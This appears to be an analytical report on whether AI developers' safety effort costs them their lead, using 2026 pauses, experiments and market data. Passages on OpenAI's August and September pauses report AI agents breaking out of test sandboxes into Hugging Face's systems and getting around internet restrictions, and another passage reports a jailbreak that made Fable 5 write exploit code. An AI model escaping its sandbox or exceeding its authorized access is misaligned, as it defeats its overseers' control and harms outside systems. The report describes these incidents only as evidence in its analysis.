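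Such safeguards can take a lot of compute. In August, as Astra neared the Critical level, OpenAI introduced monitoring with a compute overhead of about 20 percent, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If this overhead applied to all of OpenAI's research, 1/1.2 = 83 percent of the compute would be left for the research itself. If the pace of research grows with the square root of compute, as in Gan's model, it would fall to √0.83 = 91 percent of its former level, a loss of about a month of progress a year. The loss is smaller if the monitoring covers only part of the work. OpenAI was also responding to a break-in by its own AI agents, so nearing the Critical level doesn't fully explain the monitoring. But a developer with much weaker models would have had less reason to introduce it.

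According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company's newer requirements "slow the pace of model releases". OpenAI has a reason to stress this, because it wants rules that also bind its rivals. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that at the end of November the company proposed requiring all developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. If the industry adopted this rule, every developer's safety effort would rise with its capability, so the two would be correlated across developers no matter how much safety effort slowed them down.

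### How a threshold hides the cost of caution

Medical researchers have a similar problem, which epidemiologists call confounding by indication. The sickest patients get the most treatment and are also the most likely to die, so a simple comparison makes treatment look harmful even if it saves lives. With AI, the error goes the other way because the strongest developers have the heaviest safeguards, which makes the safeguards look harmless or even helpful.

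For example, suppose each unit of safety effort lowers a developer's capability by 2 points, and every developer makes one unit of safety effort for every 5 points of capability above 130.

| Developer | Capability without safety effort | Safety effort | Points lost | Actual capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 158 | 4 | 8 | 150 |
| B | 151 | 3 | 6 | 145 |
| C | 144 | 2 | 4 | 140 |

Safety effort has set all three developers back, and it has hurt the leader most, cutting A's advantage over C from 14 points to 10. Yet an observer would see that each extra unit of safety effort goes with 5 more points of capability. That 5 comes entirely from the rule, and it would be the same if a unit of safety effort lowered capability by 4 points or raised it by 1.

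Real companies don't all follow one rule. To allow for this, write

capability = a + τS + u

S = b + γ × capability + v

As before, S is safety effort and τ is its true effect on capability. γ is how much safety effort rises with each point of capability. The term u covers everything else that makes one developer stronger than another, and v covers differences in caution that have nothing to do with capability, such as what the founders believe. If u and v are unrelated, solving the two equations together gives

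naive slope = (γ × var(u) + τ × var(v)) / (γ² × var(u) + var(v))

where var, the variance, measures how widely developers differ. If safety effort doesn't respond to capability, γ is 0 and the naive slope equals τ, the true effect. If developers differ only in strength, var(v) is 0 and the slope is 1/γ, whatever the true effect is.

The next table uses τ = −2 and γ = 0.2, as in the example, and assumes that u has a standard deviation of 5 points.

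| Standard deviation of v, in units of safety effort | Naive slope |
|---|---|
| 0 | +5.0 |
| 1 | +1.5 |
| 2 | −0.6 |
| 4 | −1.6 |

The comparison gets close to the true effect of −2 only if developers differ a great deal in caution for reasons unrelated to capability.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies' promises depend on what their competitors do. In an appendix to the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic promises to delay development and release if it has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic could argue strongly that it had contained catastrophic risk. The promise holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

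If Anthropic has strong evidence that all its competitors can make a good case for safety, it also promises to match their protections and to delay its models until it can. It has not promised to delay its models in a close race against a careless rival. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate.

Under OpenAI's clause, in the version of the Preparedness Framework dated 15 April 2025, the company "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, admit the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective. The clause doesn't mention OpenAI's lead, but it is much less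 likely to apply when OpenAI is far ahead, because few rivals would then have a system dangerous enough to trigger it.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause, whether or not it was ahead, if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level. But versions of that policy from October 2024 onwards included a footnote, much like OpenAI's clause, in which Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. Anthropic now argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

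These clauses show what the companies say they would do. In February Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, a careful developer pausing while careless ones moved ahead, had not yet arisen. The best example of a leader slowing down may be Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos models for four months when, by Amodei's account, it was several months ahead. That fits the promise to delay while in the lead, but Anthropic might have held the models back anyway.

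### A race between people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested whether people become more careful when they are ahead. They recruited volunteers online and paired them to play companies in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

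The player who had gone further won a prize worth £2, and players who tied split it. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The main analysis covers 338 participants. The researchers preregistered two main predictions: players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and a player's general appetite for risk would predict their choices. Neither was right. Players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time in both the 60 and 90 percent groups, and 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later.

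When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, a player was less likely to choose Unsafe the further ahead they were. In a model that included the player's first choice, the coefficient was −0.296 (p = 0.048), which means each step ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. In a model that left out the first choice, it was −0.238 (p = 0.113). The evidence is weak because the first result only just passes the usual 5 percent test, the second fails it, and the researchers looked for this pattern after their planned tests had failed.

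The pattern also reverses after a player's own Unsafe choice. Adding up the coefficients of the first model gives the effect of a one-step lead in each situation:

| Previous round | Coefficient | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −0.296 | −26% |
| Only the rival chose Unsafe | −0.078 | −8% |
| Only the player chose Unsafe | +0.170 | +19% |
| Both chose Unsafe | +0.205 | +23% |

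In simpler models that give one figure for all four situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but this could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore doesn't support a general claim that being ahead makes people careful.

Two features of the game make its results hard to apply to companies. First, only players who won or tied could lose their earnings, so a player hopelessly behind could choose Unsafe at no risk. A real company that is behind can still be sued or lose customers after an accident. Second, the only way to get ahead was to choose Unsafe more often than the rival, so the players in front were the bolder ones. Giving some players a random head start would separate the effect of being ahead from that of being bold.

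The experiment can't show that safety effort slows real developers, because the researchers made Unsafe faster. Each player advanced one step per round plus half a step for each Unsafe choice, so whoever chose Unsafe more often won every race that didn't end in a tie. Nothing else set the players apart, so the link between Unsafe choices and winning would be visible even if leaders were more cautious. Real developers also differ in compute and talent, which can hide that link.

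The clearest result was that players copied each other. In the simpler models, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after the rival chose it. The researchers warn that this association may not be causal, but we would expect it if companies relax their safeguards when a rival does.

### Spare money

Management researchers use the term "slack-resources hypothesis" for the idea that successful companies behave better because they can afford to. Waddock and Graves (1997) tested it in *The Corporate Social Performance–Financial Performance Link* by comparing ratings of 469 large American companies' social conduct with the companies' financial results in the year before and the year after. Better ratings both followed and preceded better results, so the influence may run in both directions, and a comparison at a single date would mix the two effects. Like the AI Safety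 Index, these ratings came from outsiders, who may give profitable companies credit for having better public relations.

Accidents are harder to misrepresent. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Airlines with lower profits tended to have more accidents, especially the smaller ones. Bad management could explain some of this, since it can both lower profits and cause accidents.

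*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) dealt with that problem better because it also looked at sudden changes in companies' cash. Injury rates rose after cash losses and fell after gains, and were higher at companies with more debt. Of the three, this paper gives the strongest evidence that money itself makes companies safer.

Cohn and Wardlaw's results may not apply to the largest AI developers, because they are about companies that are short of money. Google and Meta are not short of money, yet both have lower safety grades than Anthropic. Among the five American developers, those that own more compute, directly or through a parent company, have somewhat lower grades. Money probably matters more for a smaller company such as Mistral. Many of the roughly 100 security controls that Anthropic added would take about as much work at any company, so they would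 take a larger share of a small budget.

### Pressure on the leaders

A company can be near the front and still cut safety effort if its rivals are close behind. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). OpenAI updated its risk framework in April 2025, shortly after reports that it had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4 (The Decoder, *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*). OpenAI also stopped requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation (Fortune, 2025).

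Neither company was safely ahead, so these cases don't contradict the idea that a lead makes companies careful. In December 2025, two months before it dropped the pledge, Anthropic was about three months behind Google on Epoch AI's index. Caution may depend on the size of a developer's margin, and a company can be first or second in the world with almost no margin. The four companies with the best safety grades have all weakened their pledges to pause, possibly because they are so close together.

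Companies that are behind may also use safety to win customers. Mistral, which has the weakest model of the nine, told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*) that businesses can build the safety controls they need into its open models, and that it is itself a risk for a handful of companies to decide behind closed doors what is safe. If many weak developers competed this way and backed it up with real work, careful companies would tend to trail, and caution would seem to hold developers back more than it does. But the Future of Life Institute gave Mistral its lowest grade, so Mistral doesn't produce that pattern in the index.

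Being ahead probably raises safety effort more than it lowers it. ASL-3 and the monitoring of Astra used staff and compute immediately. Most known cuts are to promises that had not yet forced anyone to stop, although OpenAI's shorter reviews would be a real reduction in safety effort.

### What the order of events can show

If a lead makes developers careful, those with more capable models at one date should later improve their safety grades. If safety effort holds developers back, those with better grades should later make smaller capability gains. The rank correlations here crudely test both ideas, using changes in the eight companies' scores between December 2025 and summer 2026.

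| Comparison | All eight companies | Without Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Capability in December and later change in safety grade | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Safety grade in December and later change in capability | −0.02 | 0.14 |

Across all eight companies, neither correlation is meaningfully different from zero. Without Meta, the companies that were ahead in December kept their grades up better than those behind, as we would expect if a lead makes developers careful. But about 1 in 10 random orderings of seven companies would show a correlation at least as strong. Meta was furthest behind in December and then improved its grade the most, probably because of its new leadership. xAI's grade may have fallen partly because it didn't answer the institute's survey. Companies with better grades did not clearly gain less capability, but six months may be too short for a delay to show up.

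A longer series of grades would help, but the order of events can still be misleading because companies act on what they expect. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it already thought that its next models might need ASL-3 protections, and it prepared those protections before it knew whether Opus 4 needed them. In the data, the safety effort would come before the more capable model, as if caution had produced the capability.

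A researcher can reduce this problem by collecting three dates for each step: when the developer began to expect a more dangerous model, when it added the safeguards, and when it released the model. The safeguards can't have started a decline in the developer's lead that began before they were added, but they are a more likely cause of one that began afterwards. Public data are too coarse for this. A company's score on Epoch AI's index changes only when it releases a better model, and those releases are often months apart, whereas OpenAI suspected in August that Astra might reach the Critical level and concluded by 1 September that it had.

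OpenAI has promised to admit publicly when it relaxes its requirements, which would at least provide an exact date for a cut in safety effort. But OpenAI would relax them because a rival had released a powerful model, and that release would shrink OpenAI's lead even if the requirements stayed the same.

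## What can the pauses and delays of 2026 show?

When a developer pauses some of its work on a known date, a researcher can compare the developer before and after, as with Meta's move to closed models. A pause of a few weeks leaves less time for other things to change. Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed down for safety reasons more than once in 2026. None of these episodes gives a usable estimate of how much caution reduces a developer's lead. The companies mostly chose to pause when their models were unusually strong, and a delay of a few weeks is too short to detect in public capability scores.

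### How to measure the effect of a pause

A natural experiment is an event outside the researcher's control that changes a developer's safety effort for reasons unrelated to its lead. If a court chose one developer at random and made it test its models for an extra month, that would be a nearly perfect natural experiment.

An event study estimates where the developer would have been without the event, usually by extending its earlier trend, and compares this with what happened. Difference in differences uses rivals as the comparison instead, subtracting the change at developers that did not pause from the change at the one that did.

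Suppose two developers each usually gain 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, or 3.5 points in three months. Developer A then pauses some of its training and Developer B does not.

| Developer | Score before the pause | Score three months later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (paused) | 150 | 152 | +2 |
| B (did not pause) | 148 | 151 | +3 |

A gained 2 points instead of the expected 3.5, so its estimated loss in an event study is 1.5 points, or 39 days of progress. But B gained only 3 points, which was also less than usual, perhaps because new chips arrived late for everyone. Subtracting B's gain from A's leaves out whatever slowed both developers. This difference in differences is 2 − 3 = −1 point, or a loss of 26 days.

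This comparison works only if A and B would have gained equally without the pause. Researchers call this assumption "parallel trends" and check it by looking at whether the two developers made similar gains before the pause.

OpenAI and Anthropic fail this check on revenue. OpenAI's revenue grew 18 percent between the first and second quarters of 2026, to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's passed $11.5 billion, according to Liu (2026), in Yicai's *急踩刹车，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* puts Anthropic's revenue at $33.2 billion for the first nine months and $16.96 billion for the third quarter. That leaves less than $5 billion for the first quarter, so Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second. OpenAI paused training after that, so anyone who used Anthropic as the comparison would blame the pause for a gap that had already opened.

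Developers' capabilities may also be improving at different rates. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent August to October inside Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If Anthropic sped up more than its rivals did, a pause there would look less harmful to its lead than it was.

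### Anthropic holds back Mythos

Anthropic held its Mythos models back from February to June because of what they could do. In April it called Mythos too dangerous for the public, according to Tech Trenches, a blog by a software developer who distrusts the company's warnings. During the delay, Anthropic kept selling its other models and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro.

Just before the hold ended, Anthropic's best public model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 3 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, or about 11 weeks of progress. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, and the gap shrank to about a week because the release made existing progress public. Epoch AI scores models that people can use, so a delayed release looks like a loss of capability even if research continues at full speed.

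This makes it hard to check Amodei's estimate that the hold used up a significant part of a several-month lead. He is probably right about the public lead, since rivals had four months to release their own models. But outsiders don't know how well Mythos would have scored in February, or how much Anthropic improved it before June. They also can't tell how much sooner OpenAI would have released its next model if Mythos had been on sale.

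Anthropic also held Mythos back when the company was, by Amodei's account, unusually far ahead. A large lead tends to shrink anyway as rivals release their next models, so a before-and-after comparison would exaggerate how much the hold reduced Anthropic's lead. Anthropic lost some sales because of the hold, but the hold was in place for most of the quarter in which the company's revenue more than doubled.

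### OpenAI pauses training

In July, during a test, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to be working in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), but OpenAI had given some sandboxed models access to a third-party service so that they could install software. The break-in therefore probably depended on how OpenAI had set up its tests as well as on how capable its models were.

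On 7 August OpenAI decided that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking ability, and slowed its development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Astra had played no part in the break-in.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both events as reasons for the pause the company announced on 18 August. For two weeks, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold until restarting it on 28 August. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

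An event study needs a start date, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't give one for the two-week pause. The pause also came with lasting changes, including new monitoring with a compute overhead of about 20 percent. Comparing OpenAI before and after August would therefore measure the combined effect of two lost weeks and permanently slower research.

OpenAI's rivals did not stop. Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* presented Meta as speeding up.

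The pause barely affected the next release. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra would be available soon. Liu reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said he still expected a new model shortly and that the pause would affect later ones. Any delay should therefore have shown up in Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI halted that model's rollout on 28 September because of a new problem, saying it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

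A few days earlier, OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models again after an agent got around its internet restrictions, the Press Trust of India reported. Because the two pauses and a cancelled release overlap, nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each one delayed GPT-6.2 Astra, which was available by December.

OpenAI also "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring, Altman said in an August interview that Mowshowitz quotes. By Gan's square-root rule, moving 5 to 10 percent of its research compute to this work would slow OpenAI by 9 to 19 days a year. That is about as long as the August pause, but the delay would recur every year the shift lasts.

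### Anthropic delays a training run

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei wrote that no safety incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

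This is the closest of the 2026 pauses to a natural experiment because no incident prompted it. But Anthropic raised its standard for the next generation of models, so the decision still depended on how capable it expected them to be. It may also have depended on Anthropic's lead. One reader of StanislavKrym's post suspects that American companies are less worried about losing their lead because they have made it harder for Chinese developers to copy their models.

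The timing is also uncertain, because only Anthropic knows when it originally planned to start. Another reader asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Tech Trenches is sceptical but accepts that Anthropic moved something. The company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October prospectus, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk.

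Anthropic kept releasing models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical employees had already switched to safety and security projects, and more than 100 others were following. Glass.ai had counted only 119 people working full time on safety at Anthropic, though it may have used a different definition. If the next model is late or weak, the loss of these employees could be as much the cause as the six weeks.

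Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that such a delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

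The estimates differ so much partly because Anthropic delayed one training run but didn't stop its research. Its researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay, and its chips can do other work. A run that starts in January should therefore produce a better model than the same run would have produced in November. Amodei's six weeks is a reasonable upper limit on the delay to this one model. Lifland's figure is a better guide to Anthropic's longer-term position, but it comes from a model of AI progress that nobody has been able to test on a real pause.

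Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Lifland thinks this rule, if Anthropic kept to it, would matter more than the six-week delay and would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

### Why the triggers matter

The table orders the pauses by how closely their triggers depended on capability, starting with the weakest link.

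| Pause | Trigger | Likely error in a before-and-after comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, November to January | A higher standard for the next generation of models | Exaggerates the loss if Anthropic would not have started in November anyway |
| OpenAI's training pause, August | A break-in by other models, and Astra nearing the Critical level | Hides the loss if progress was speeding up |
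| OpenAI's second training pause and the halt to GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Agents and models that exceeded their authority | Exaggerates the loss if the model would have sold badly |
| Anthropic's hold on Mythos, February to June | The model's own capabilities | Exaggerates the loss if an unusually large lead would have shrunk anyway |

The August pause is more useful evidence than the September ones because the break-in involved other models but also delayed Astra, so Astra's delay was partly bad luck. But The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* reported that Altman gave a different reason for the pause, writing that "model progress is now extremely rapid". If a company pauses because its models are improving unusually fast, its scores may keep rising quickly afterwards, and the pause will appear not to have slowed it.

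Researchers could also make the opposite error and attribute weak results to caution when a training run had simply gone badly. Some Chinese internet users, whom Liu quotes, suggested that companies might blame safety for such failures. OpenAI's long delays and detailed technical changes make this unlikely for August, but outsiders can't rule it out.

### Could anyone detect a six-week delay?

At 14 points a year, six weeks of progress is 1.6 points on Epoch AI's index, and two weeks is 0.54. Gemini 3 Pro's scores in two editions of the index differ by 0.56 points, so mixing editions could hide a two-week pause or make it look as if one had happened.

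Using a single edition avoids this problem, but companies still release models at irregular times. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days later. If a developer's internal models improve steadily but it releases one every 48 days, its public score jumps by 1.8 points at each release and is flat in between. On a random day, its public score is therefore between 0 and 1.8 points below that of its internal models.

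If every value in that range is equally likely, the standard deviation of the error is 1.8/√12 = 0.53 points. Difference in differences uses four scores (two developers, before and after), so if their errors are independent, the combined standard deviation is 0.53 × √4 = 1.06 points. The 95 percent margin of error is about ±2.1 points, which is larger than the effect of a six-week delay.

| Delay in progress | Index points | Similar pauses needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting it |
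|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.6 | 4 |
| 2 weeks | 0.54 | about 30 |
| 3 days (Lifland's upper figure) | 0.12 | several hundred |

These numbers are optimistic because they assume that progress is perfectly steady and benchmarks measure capability without error. Even under these assumptions, a researcher who studied one six-week pause would have only about a one in three chance of detecting it. The failure to find a drop after OpenAI's August pause is therefore almost no evidence that the pause was harmless.

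A longer pause would be easier to detect. If holding back Mythos delayed Anthropic's public models by the full four months, the delay would amount to 4.7 points, more than twice the margin of error. But Anthropic held Mythos back because it was so capable, so a better measurement of its lead would not isolate the effect of caution.

### When rivals slow down too

Difference in differences assumes that one developer's pause does not affect the others. Violations of this assumption, called interference, are a serious problem here because AI companies copy each other, compete for the same customers and react to the same incidents.

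Suppose a pause slows OpenAI by six weeks, while Anthropic slows by four weeks over the same period. The difference in differences is two weeks. What this means depends on why Anthropic slowed:

- If Anthropic slowed because the Hugging Face break-in alarmed it, it would have slowed even if OpenAI had carried on. OpenAI therefore gave up six weeks of its lead, and the estimate is four weeks too low.
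- If Anthropic slowed because OpenAI did, it would otherwise have kept its pace. OpenAI then really lost only two weeks of its lead, and the estimate is right.

Some evidence supports the first explanation. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the break-in started a broader shift in how AI companies think about scaling safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had also broken into outside systems during tests. By November, Anthropic was delaying pretraining and OpenAI wrote that it was "pacing the development and release" of its models. Because both leading companies were slowing down, neither is a suitable comparison for the other.

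Chinese developers did not announce similar pauses, but they follow American developers closely. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader. If drafting gives Chinese developers six months of progress and American companies hold back their models for an extra six months, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap may hardly change. ChinaTalk therefore expects delayed releases to preserve the American lead, and limits on compute or research methods to reduce it.

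By that reasoning, holding back Mythos probably set Anthropic back less against Chinese rivals than against OpenAI, which had similar models of its own and less need to copy. The pretraining delay should help followers more than holding back Mythos did, because Anthropic kept releasing new models for them to learn from. But copying may be getting harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new protections have cut the data others harvest from its models by 90 to 99 percent. If this lasts, followers will slow down less when Anthropic pauses, and it will lose more of its lead over them.

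### What Anthropic's share price shows

Event studies are most common in finance, where researchers measure how a company's share price responds to news. They calculate an abnormal return, the actual change in price minus the change they would expect from the rest of the market's movement. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, so an event study might seem able to show what investors thought the pretraining delay would cost.

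Amodei's essay came out on Monday 30 November. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent that morning and closed up 15.9 percent, at $106.45. The rise isn't clear evidence that investors thought the delay was good for the company, because MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, added Anthropic to its global indexes the same day, and funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares.

The shares opened 5.2 percent higher and rose another 10.2 percent by the close, when the index change took effect. This suggests that index funds caused much of the rise. However, Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* shows that MSCI had announced the change about ten days earlier, so other investors could have bought in advance. Joining an index also doesn't guarantee a rise. SpaceX fell nearly 7 percent on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100, according to The Standard's *Anthropic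 secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* lists a third possible cause, an analyst's estimate that Anthropic's annualised revenue could approach $89.1 billion by December. The delay was also not entirely new, since investors could have read about it in the prospectus a month earlier.

It is also difficult to estimate how Anthropic's shares would have moved on a normal day. Researchers usually base this estimate on months of trading, but the shares had traded for only six days, during which they closed as high as $97.17 and fell back to $91.88. Even a clean result would measure expected profits, which could rise because customers trust a careful company more, while its models still fell behind.

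## Which outside shocks or controlled tests could isolate the effect?

No event or law up to December 2026 isolates the effect of safety effort on a developer's lead. The cleanest evidence comes from tests that run the same model with and without a safeguard, but these measure the resources the safeguard uses, not its effect on the lead. A developer could get much closer to an answer by randomly choosing how long it reviews some of its models.

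### What a usable shock must do

Because companies mostly chose their own pauses in 2026, a researcher would prefer a change in safety effort that came from outside. Such a change is useful if it passes three tests:

- It really changes safety effort. A law that demands what a developer already does changes nothing.
- It happens for reasons unrelated to the developer's lead, or to things that affect the lead, such as compute.
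- It affects the lead only by changing safety effort.

Economists call something that passes all three an instrument. Suppose a regulator picks half of a large group of developers by lottery and orders them to test their models more. Some already test a lot and barely change, so safety effort rises by only 0.5 units on average. Six months later, the chosen developers are 1 point behind the others in capability. Because the lottery is unrelated to compute, money or talent, those differences average out in a large group. One unit of safety effort therefore lowers capability by 1 / 0.5 = 2 points.

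Side effects can ruin this calculation. Take the earlier equation, capability = a + τS + βC, in which τ is the true effect of safety effort and β is the effect of ten times as much compute. If a shock raises safety effort by π and also changes compute by κ, capability changes by τπ + βκ. Dividing by π gives

estimate = τ + βκ/π

With τ = −2, β = 10 and π = 0.5, a shock that also cuts developers' compute by about 20 percent (κ = −0.1) gives an estimate of −4, twice the true effect. The same side effect distorts the estimate more when the shock changes safety effort less.

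A regression discontinuity uses a rule that applies only above a cut-off. For example, when a scholarship goes only to students with at least 80 marks, those with 79 and 80 are otherwise nearly alike, so a sudden gap in their later earnings probably comes from the scholarship. The method needs many cases close to the cut-off. It fails if people can choose their side of the cut-off, or if something else changes at the same point.

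### Two government actions against Anthropic

In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The Pentagon wanted the right to use any AI model it bought "for any lawful purpose", and Anthropic had asked for exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance (Fortune, 2026). In early March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, which also restricts defence contractors. Anthropic sued. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

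The designation cannot serve as an instrument because an instrument has to cause the safety effort, and here Anthropic's safety effort (giving up a sale) caused the designation. The case can still be used to estimate the cost of refusing a customer. One cost is the contract itself, which was worth up to $200 million, or less than 2 percent of what Anthropic earned in the second quarter of 2026. The other is whatever the government's reaction cost the company elsewhere, which depends on who is in power and would not arise if a developer refused the same terms from a bank.

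Refusing also brought a benefit. Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* reported that most of Anthropic's fights with the White House had strengthened its reputation among the engineers it wants to hire. A fair estimate of the refusal's effect should include this gain.

The other government action was the suspension of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released the model on 9 June, alongside Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. Three days later the government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The order came in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Amodei, according to SAN's *Anthropic suspends latest AI models after historic Trump administration order*. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026)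 describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after about 18 days offline.

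The government acted because of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found prompts that made Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. An official told Axios that the claim had alarmed the administration, which had earlier tried and failed to stop the release, according to 9to5Mac. Anthropic replied that every model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. It still trained a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and answers, which blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time.

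Some observers saw the order as punishment for the Pentagon dispute. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued in Fortune (2026) that the administration's vague rules are in practice stricter for organisations it dislikes. An arbitrary punishment would make a better natural experiment than a careful ruling, because it would depend less on the model's strength. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same, capability may not have been the direct trigger. But the government had worried about this model before its release because of what Mythos-class models can do, so the order is still closely linked to Anthropic's lead.

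The suspension also affected the company's lead in ways unrelated to caution. It took the company's best model away from its foreign staff, which could slow research, and it showed customers that the US government can shut off a product overnight. OpenAI isn't a clean comparison either, because the government asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

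### What happened to customers and revenue

Ramp, a business payments company, publishes a monthly estimate of how many American businesses pay for each developer's AI. Its figures cover the months around both government actions.

| Month in 2026 | What happened | Anthropic, share of businesses | Change in points | OpenAI, share of businesses | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | First full month after the Pentagon's designation | 34.4% | +3.8 | 32.3% | −2.9 |
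| May | Month before Fable 5 | 41.0% | +2.5 | 39.5% | −0.1 |
| June | Fable 5 launched and suspended | 42.4% | +1.4 | 39.5% | −0.1 |
| July | Fable 5 back on sale | 43.5% | +1.1 | 39.7% | +0.2 |

The April figures come from Tech Times' *Claude Overtakes ChatGPT in U.S. Business AI Payments for the First Time* (2026). Ramp then changed its method, so the April and May levels are not comparable.

In Ramp's data, Anthropic passed OpenAI in the month after the Pentagon's designation, gaining 3.8 points compared with an average of about 2 points a month over the previous year. It was already rising fast because of Claude Code, its programming tool, so the designation probably didn't cause the gain. But given these figures, it's unlikely that large numbers of ordinary businesses left. Ramp's sample leans towards technology companies with venture funding, and it can easily miss losses among defence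 contractors.

Something other than the Fable 5 suspension probably caused Anthropic's slowdown in June. Relative to OpenAI, Anthropic gained 2.6 points in May and 1.5 in June, so a difference in differences puts the loss at 1.1 points. But the slowdown continued after the suspension ended. Anthropic's relative gain shrank to 0.9 points in July, when Fable 5 was back on sale for the whole month.

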